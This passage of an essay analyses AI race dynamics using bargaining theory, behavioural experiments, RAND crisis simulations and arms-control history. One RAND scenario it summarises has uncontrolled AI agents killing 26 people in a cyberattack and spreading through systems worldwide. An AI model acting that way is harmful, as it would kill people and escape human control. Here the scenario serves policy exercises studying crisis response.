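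The advantage of moving first causes a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot deter this, since the victim cannot retaliate. This is a difficulty for Tomasik, who concedes that the race for the first AGI is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but hopes for cooperation in the many smaller steps along the way. A country may cooperate in all those steps and still break its word at the last one. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon doubts that the first-strike advantage often causes wars on its own. He thinks that even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated it, it mostly made other disputes harder to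 settle.

He also doubts that two states would fail to cooperate in a pure trust dilemma, since each would only have to tell the other that it was willing to hold back. This is awkward for Katzke and Futerman, who see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma and still worry about it. But they can reasonably answer that the US government does not know whether the Chinese government finds superintelligence more frightening or more tempting, and that a Chinese government that was secretly tempted would also say it was willing to hold back.

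**Indivisible stakes.** Perhaps only one side can control a superintelligent system, just as only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation, because states can compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation describes a more elaborate lottery, in which two countries that trust the same war simulator run it once and give the disputed territory to the simulated winner.

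A 60/40 lottery for control of the AI system would be worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, the same as the agreed split. But B would have a 60 per cent chance of losing the draw and getting nothing, and if it could still race after losing, it would. This illustrates why Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, which leaves two explanations for bargaining failure instead of three.

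### Promises about income

Private traders often solve commitment problems with escrow, in which each deposits money with a third party and loses it if they break the deal. Ord recommends this for moral trade, but no deposit a great power would plausibly hand over can match the value of controlling the future. Most proposals for AI instead try to get promises early, while nobody knows who will win.

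In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought that companies could start by promising, for example, to share any profits above a trillion dollars a year equally among everyone in the world. A company that considers such profits very unlikely gives up almost nothing by making this promise.

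O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues turned this into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a legally binding commitment to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. The rate would rise in steps, as in a progressive income tax, based on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent on the slice from there to 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the slice from 1 to 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

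If world product were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion on the second slice and $200 billion on the third. The total of $209 billion, about a tenth of its profits, would be a very large sum for charity, but the company would still have a strong incentive to reach that level of profit before its competitors.

A more generous sharing rule would do more to discourage racing. If, in the worked example, the winner had to give the loser 20 per cent, A would expect 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.476 from racing after its breakthrough, which is less than the 0.54 it gets by keeping the agreement. A would keep the agreement until it was about 95 per cent sure of winning. But the calculation assumes that A would keep its promise to share even after breaking its promise to slow down. A court can probably enforce a windfall clause against a rich company, but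 it is much less likely to succeed against a company or government whose AI has made it more powerful than the court.

### Sharing access and control

Money may also be the wrong thing to offer a government that fears military defeat. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the financial proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as compute. Access and resources are harder to take back than a promised payment. A country keeps the engineers it has trained and the data centres it has built even if relations worsen. This also makes access and resources risky to share, because the recipient could use them to join the race or could lose control of what it builds.

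In Fearon's model, a rising state can have good reason to share its gains in this way, because giving away some of its new strength may prevent an attack. This is how he interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too. The bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader keeps handing over older discoveries, works on a similar principle.

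Shared control goes further, since A would need B's consent to use the most powerful systems. Lecture notes entitled *The Causes of War* list shared control and side payments as general solutions to indivisible stakes. For AI, shared control could mean a joint project, or chips that run a large training job only if both governments authorise it. In the worked example, A could then do little with a breakthrough without B's consent, so its chance of winning alone would not jump to 80 per cent.

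The arrangement is only as strong as its physical safeguards. If the data centre is in A's territory, A can send in soldiers to seize it. Tomasik raises the same worry about a civilisation spread over many galaxies, where a distant region could destroy the inspectors sent to check on it. He suggests that every region should contain a mixture of all the factions, each strong enough to restrain the others. On Earth, both countries would host data centres and staff from both sides, so neither could seize everything at once. This would also let either side block a decision, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

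In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could eventually enforce iron-clad contracts. This would solve much of Fearon's commitment problem, but not during the race to build superintelligence, when rivals would still need to trust each other.

### When values can be traded

MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on what happens after that, when groups with different values divide up enormous resources. Suppose most people want a future that appeals to common sense, while a minority of utilitarians want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would think the result nearly perfect. The same resources can even satisfy different values. People who care only about bliss and people who care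 mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

This works badly for values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. If two groups each want every galaxy used in their own specific way, neither can give up resources without a proportional loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such values may become more common as people get richer and satisfy their ordinary wants. Having similar values does not necessarily help. In the Forethought essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, and each would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with the other.

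Some agents have values that lead them to reject compromise. Tomasik imagines one who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer a 50 per cent chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle. Offering people money to give up something sacred, such as a holy site, can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on something the other side holds sacred. A government that regards technological leadership as a matter of national honour might therefore respond better to recognition or a symbolic concession than to a payment.

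These obstacles are less serious for the AI race than they look. Two sides with linear values and no interest in each other's goals have nothing to gain from trade, but both still benefit from surviving. In the worked example, two such sides gain 0.20 between them because a catastrophe is less likely. Even an agent that prefers all-or-nothing gambles, like Tomasik's, could accept a lottery for control after a safer period of development if it trusted the other side to honour the result.

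### Threats

People who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice, whether or not he pays, and that the harm may be very large if she carries out the threat. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce, so carrying out threats with even a small share of the world's resources could cancel most of the value of the future. People with scruples may also lose most of what they have to people without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. They admit that they have not looked closely at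 the problem and that little public writing on it exists, partly because discussing threats may encourage them.

Rivals might also rush to commit themselves first. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Openness could help, because a country watching its rival closely can spot a dangerous commitment in preparation. It could also make things worse, because a commitment only puts pressure on a rival who can see it, so openness gives countries more reason to make one.

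Even generous offers can reward bad behaviour. Ord worries that someone might start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay them to stop, and a government could similarly announce an AI programme to be paid to abandon it. He replies that people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. This is a reasonable answer for vegetarians, but a country threatened with a reckless AI project cannot refuse to deal as easily. It also has what Ord calls a problem of counterfactual trust, because it cannot tell whether the other government would have gone ahead without the payment. Inspectors cannot resolve this, since they can only establish what a country is actually doing.

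### Who is left out

Bargains reflect power, and Tomasik acknowledges that in a compromise "might makes right", whatever people think about fairness. In the worked example, a third country with no chance of winning the race has nothing to offer either side, so it gets no share. It does benefit from the fall in the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent, which may matter more to its citizens than anything else in the deal. But it would have to live in a future that two other countries had divided between them. Future generations and animals are in an even weaker position.

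But some people in the bargain may care about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if only a few people care about the welfare of digital minds, and protecting those minds is cheap, those few could pay everybody else to do it. They also observe that a tiny fraction of all resources would give the holders of some moral views nearly everything they want. This depends on the bargain including enough different people. If a handful of leaders control AI, they warn, the group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Under majority rule, a majority can ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

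Before anyone is sure of winning, a powerful country has some reason to support a rule that protects losers, since it may lose. But a weak group that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. Tomasik says he would not want the small movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to settle early for too little, but he also cites Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. The common good principle avoids this haggling by giving everyone a claim on the benefits, whether or not they could have taken part in the race. However, the people it protects cannot enforce it, so the developers and governments that sign would have to find a way to hold each other to it.

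## Experiments and simulation games

Rivals do not always take a deal that would leave all of them better off, even when nobody is bluffing. Researchers have studied this by paying volunteers to play games in which a group must give up some money to avoid losing more. Others have asked officials and analysts to act out an AI crisis.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether a group would reach a target if every member suffered when the group failed. Six players each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

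An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody pays, a player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. Only the 90 per cent version therefore gives a selfish group a clear reason to reach the target. Even then, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated that version. Groups in the other versions generally failed. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because those players knew the exact risk and could work out that paying was worthwhile.

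*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if the group was culturally mixed. The messages had no effect on determined free riders, but they helped cooperative players to keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. This is mildly encouraging for cooperation between people from different countries. However, members of a mixed group share one fund and one danger, so the result does not show how people treat foreigners who are competing with their compatriots.

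### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when the target is uncertain. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €20 that they could not spend and €11 to buy chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the target, each member lost €15.

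In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips. Each student would end up with €32.50 if everyone bought 15, and €16 if nobody bought any. In another version, the group needed between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number only after everyone had paid. Before paying, students in every version proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

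| Version | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and loss both known | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| Size of loss unknown (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 | 98% |
| Target unknown (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 | 18% |
| Both unknown | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the target sharply reduced cooperation. Of the 20 groups that did not know the target, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 per cent. When students knew the target, only two groups failed, each because a single student bought far fewer chips than promised.

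The payoffs explain the difference. With a known target of 150, a student whose nine colleagues have bought 135 chips can save €15 by buying the last 15. With an unknown target, no chip is decisive. Each chip beyond the hundredth costs €1 and reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. The usual €0.05 brings each student's gain to €0.20. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer loses €0.80 on the chip while the group gains €1.

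The danger point in AI is at least as uncertain, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before its makers lose control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. Much like the student, a developer deciding whether to train a slightly stronger system keeps most of the benefit of going ahead and bears only part of a small extra risk.

This is a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that mutual understanding of the danger might make enforcement largely unnecessary. The Magdeburg students knew the range of possible targets, the odds and the size of the loss, but they failed every time when they didn't know the exact target. With AI, nobody knows the odds either. In other threshold experiments, not knowing the odds reduced cooperation even more, though groups did better if members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

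In a follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if uncertainty about the tipping point was small and fail to cooperate if it exceeded a certain level. Their laboratory results strongly supported this. For AI, research that narrows down when systems become dangerous may do more to encourage cooperation than further proof that a disaster would be terrible.

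Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that change the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that refuse to join. In a 2008 World Bank background paper, *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin also favours penalties, along with prompt public information about who is cooperating. He adds that cooperators should be able to punish a defector without ceasing to cooperate themselves. This matters for AI because in some proposed bargains, such as Stafford and Trager's, the punishment for cheating is that everyone resumes racing, which brings back the danger. Cutting off a cheat's access to chips or markets would avoid that.

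The four versions of the Magdeburg game differed only in what the students knew, so the experiment is good evidence that the unknown target caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about governments and companies, which have far more than €30 at stake and can negotiate for years. EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* acknowledges that real negotiations are more complex but argues that the basic incentive problem is the same. The problem may be worse for AI. Contributions in these games add up, so a generous player can partly make up for a selfish one, but a careful AI developer may be unable to prevent a disaster caused by a careless one.

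### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied an explicit race. They recruited people online and had each pair play competing companies developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also has a higher immediate payoff, as the table shows.

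| Payment per round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and companies tied for the lead split the prize. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

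Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither. (They added the 10 per cent version later.)

The rules may explain why raising the maximum risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move wins a nine-round race. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, that single move carries only a 10 per cent risk. Playing Unsafe once earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and splitting the prize.

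When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data further, they found that players responded to each other. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who began with an Unsafe move were also more likely to play Unsafe later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to play Unsafe more often, but in the full analysis this effect was barely statistically significant, and only after allowing for each player's first move. It also applied to cases in which both players had just played Safe. If a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. But other research supports the idea that laggards gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took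 more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. The desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model also takes more risks.

They also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk is low, the most successful strategy is always to play Unsafe. At 60 per cent it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to start with Safe and then copy. But the simulation fitted people's real choices best when the simulated players hardly responded to payoffs, so it is only a rough guide to why people behaved as they did.

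If competitors do copy each other, preventing the first unsafe move would be especially valuable because it would also prevent the unsafe moves made in response. But Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not plan this part of the analysis in advance and cannot show that one player's move caused the next. Their game had no pledges, inspections or penalties, and they leave tests of these, and of a coordinated slowdown, to future work. A setback in the game hurt only the company that suffered it, so the experiment is better evidence about commercial rivalry than about a race in which one developer's accident could harm everyone.

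### Acting out a crisis

Role-play exercises can include diplomacy, secret intelligence and domestic politics, which are hard to fit into a laboratory game. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the AI race, participants play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games held over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did the difficulty of making them robust. This fits the theory of commitment problems but is not an independent test of it, because the facilitators help decide what happens after each move and then interpret the results, and their beliefs about AI can influence both.

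According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to 16 people spend two hours on a fictional crisis. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them, they discuss what to recommend to the president, then discuss it again when the crisis takes a new turn. RAND has used the format for several scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

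*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the series, describes a scenario that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. RAND ran the scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

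The players' preferred approach to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

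Being able to trace AI attacks quickly could therefore help prevent a war as well as stop the attack. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four exercises suggested investing in this ability, partly because RAND deliberately withheld the culprit's identity in the first half of the scenario. Since everyone played an American official, the exercises show when Americans might ask China for help, but not whether China would believe them or agree.

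*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario that is closer to a race. Players learn that China has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

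In both scenarios, players turned towards cooperation when they saw AI itself as the greater threat, without first coming to like or trust the Chinese government. But RAND did not assign these views at random, and it had no control group. An official who already distrusted China may have played down the safety risks for that reason. If so, a better briefing on those risks would not have changed the recommendation.

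## Historical attempts to control dangerous technology

Players in a crisis exercise can recommend cooperation without giving anything up, but real agreements have sometimes required governments to make concessions. Four questions make past attempts easier to compare: who had to agree, what, if anything, was checked, what each side gained, and whether behaviour changed.

The last question is the hardest, because countries often promise to give up things they do not want. Greenwood found that no agreement had stopped a technology the United States wanted and could build. This suggests a strict test for any agreement, namely whether it made a party give up something it wanted and could have had. Tomasik reports that Greenwood found one possible Soviet case, a limit on the number of separately targeted warheads on existing missiles.

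An agreement can fail this test and still be useful. In a trust dilemma, a country may want a weapon only because it fears its rival will build one. If a treaty removes that fear, the country no longer wants the weapon. To judge the treaty fairly, historians have to compare what the country did with what it would have done without the treaty, which they can only estimate.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt concerned the atomic bomb. In 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk.

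After Hiroshima, such ideas became respectable. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, published a detailed plan. The committee thought that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's supply of nuclear raw materials and run every plant with military uses, while countries kept their own power stations. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The committee also hoped to treat nuclear fuel so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

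President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made the plan tougher. He presented it on 14 June 1946, opening with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

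| | Baruch Plan (United States) | Gromyko Plan (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up only at a later stage | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Control | An international authority owns or manages dangerous activities | Two UN committees exchange information and oversee compliance |
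| Breaches | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, both secret. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead, while Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm when it still had few ways to check what the Soviet Union was building.

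In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. No country had given anything up, so the plan fails Greenwood's test completely. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs between them in 1947, all of them American, and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to save it. Many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and advanced industry. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had committed himself to building one after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The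 two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

Secrecy and confusion made things worse. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed that 196 bombs were available, when there were about seven. Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto, although the veto hardly mattered because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council decided.

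Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that international control would have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or there had been much less conflict over Europe and Asia. Their argument is persuasive about the American side, but historians know less about Soviet decisions, and this is a single case that one large shock might have changed. The case is weak evidence that international control can never work. It more strongly supports the idea that officials may back a radical plan only while it requires no sacrifice from them, as Baruch's team did.

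### Why inspections are hard to agree on

The dispute over inspectors was an early example of the conflict between reassurance and secrecy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict is the reason arms control agreements are scarce. A country could end fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

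In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another monitors it. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out about the new weapons. The effort costs *k*, success is worth *G*, and a state loses the benefit of the deal, *S*, once the other side knows that it has cheated. Ignoring the discount on later payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

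[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

For example, when *S* = 20, *G* = 100 and *k* = 1, the monitor needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a failed secret effort if such an effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 65 per cent. Faster weapons development therefore requires much better inspections.

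But there is also an upper limit on openness, beyond which the monitor learns so much that it would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. If that limit comes at a detection rate of 50 per cent, a deal is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Countries can agree to limit weapons without inspections when they can check on their rivals from outside. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London between the world wars limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the yards. The same powers never agreed on limits for aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have verified compliance, and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how few munitions it had. In the Cold War, satellites let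 each side count the other's missiles in silos, which allowed the SALT I agreement of 1972.

Careful design can also reduce the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. They settled for much narrower access, with a sensor at one production plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides destroyed missiles they had already deployed, so the treaty does better than most on the wider test. Greenwood still thought it had stopped only one use of a known technology. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

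Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong when one side fails to see the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, but American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A neutral inspectorate that reveals only whether a country is complying would avoid the trade-off in principle, but governments that remember Iraq may not trust any inspectorate to be neutral.

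Coe and Vaynman explain well why treaties covered some weapons and not others, and the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. However, they chose which cases to study, and states also sign treaties for reasons other than saving money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including military advantage. For example, some American supporters of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty hoped for disarmament, others for stability, and others for an advantage over the Soviet Union. A signed treaty is therefore weak evidence that two rivals have become friendlier.

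### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and since 1970 its main task has been to check compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty allows five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons for the time being, and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to build any, in return for civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs either.

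Each member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors then audit the records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has removed material. This is practical because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make these materials are usually large. But for a long time inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme whose full extent emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules that gives inspectors more information and wider access, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

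In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb in 2006.

The two superpowers gave up almost nothing they wanted under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Some weaker countries did give up something they wanted. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, started nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned them. But both relied on American protection and came under heavy American pressure, so the treaty was only part of the reason.

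This history gives some support to Stafford and Trager's bargain of exchanging technology for restraint. However, the NPT persuaded countries that were far behind to stay out of the race, but it did not end the race between the leaders. By the time the treaty took effect, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons offer the closest comparison between an agreement without inspections and one with them. Each bans a whole class of weapons, and most countries have joined both. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that countries weigh a weapon's military value against its horror when they decide whether to limit it. Germs and poison gas are horrible and hard to use effectively in battle, so they are relatively easy to renounce.

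The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States gave up nothing it still wanted. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth in 1992. Members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose military and commercial secrets, an extreme case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

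The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit the sites. Chemical companies helped design inspections that would protect their trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gives those countries a reason to join. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

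Even so, some members cheated. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and the organisation's investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons again in later years. Also, not every member gave up something it valued, since Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985. But the United States also gave up the newer chemical weapons meant to replace it.

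Inspections probably explain part of the difference between the two treaties. But the chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States had less use for such weapons and were more willing to admit inspectors. Biological weapons might have been much harder to control even with inspectors, because chemical stockpiles are bulky, whereas a laboratory can destroy a germ culture before a visit and regrow it later from a tiny sample.

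### Science, safety and the ozone layer

Outside arms control, researchers and governments have cooperated in ways that demanded less of them, or offered more in return.

| Case | Who had to agree | What anyone checked | What participants gained | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European physics laboratory (1954) | Twelve founding states | Budgets and research plans | Machines too expensive for one country | Countries pooled civilian research |
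| Pugwash conferences (from 1957) | Individual scientists from both sides of the Cold War | Nothing | Private contact and technical ideas | Participants helped prepare the ground for later treaties |
| American sharing of nuclear safety devices (from the 1960s) | The United States and the recipient | Very little | Less danger of accidental or unauthorised use | Some rivals learned about better safeguards |
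| Asilomar meeting on gene splicing (1975) | About 140 people, mostly scientists | Funders later checked laboratories | A way to resume research safely | Researchers delayed some experiments, then followed safety rules |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Eventually every UN member | Reported production and trade | Protection from ultraviolet light, and aid for poorer countries | Production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals almost ended |
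| IPCC, the UN's climate science panel (1988) | Member governments | Published research | A shared account of the science | Negotiators had better evidence, but no duty to cut emissions |

The Montreal Protocol passes Greenwood's test most clearly. Chemical companies stopped making products they could have kept selling at a profit. But they were able to develop and sell substitutes, and the protocol's trade restrictions made it expensive for a country to stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the same kind of penalty based on their experiments. A frontier developer that gave up its most capable systems would have no equally profitable substitute to sell.

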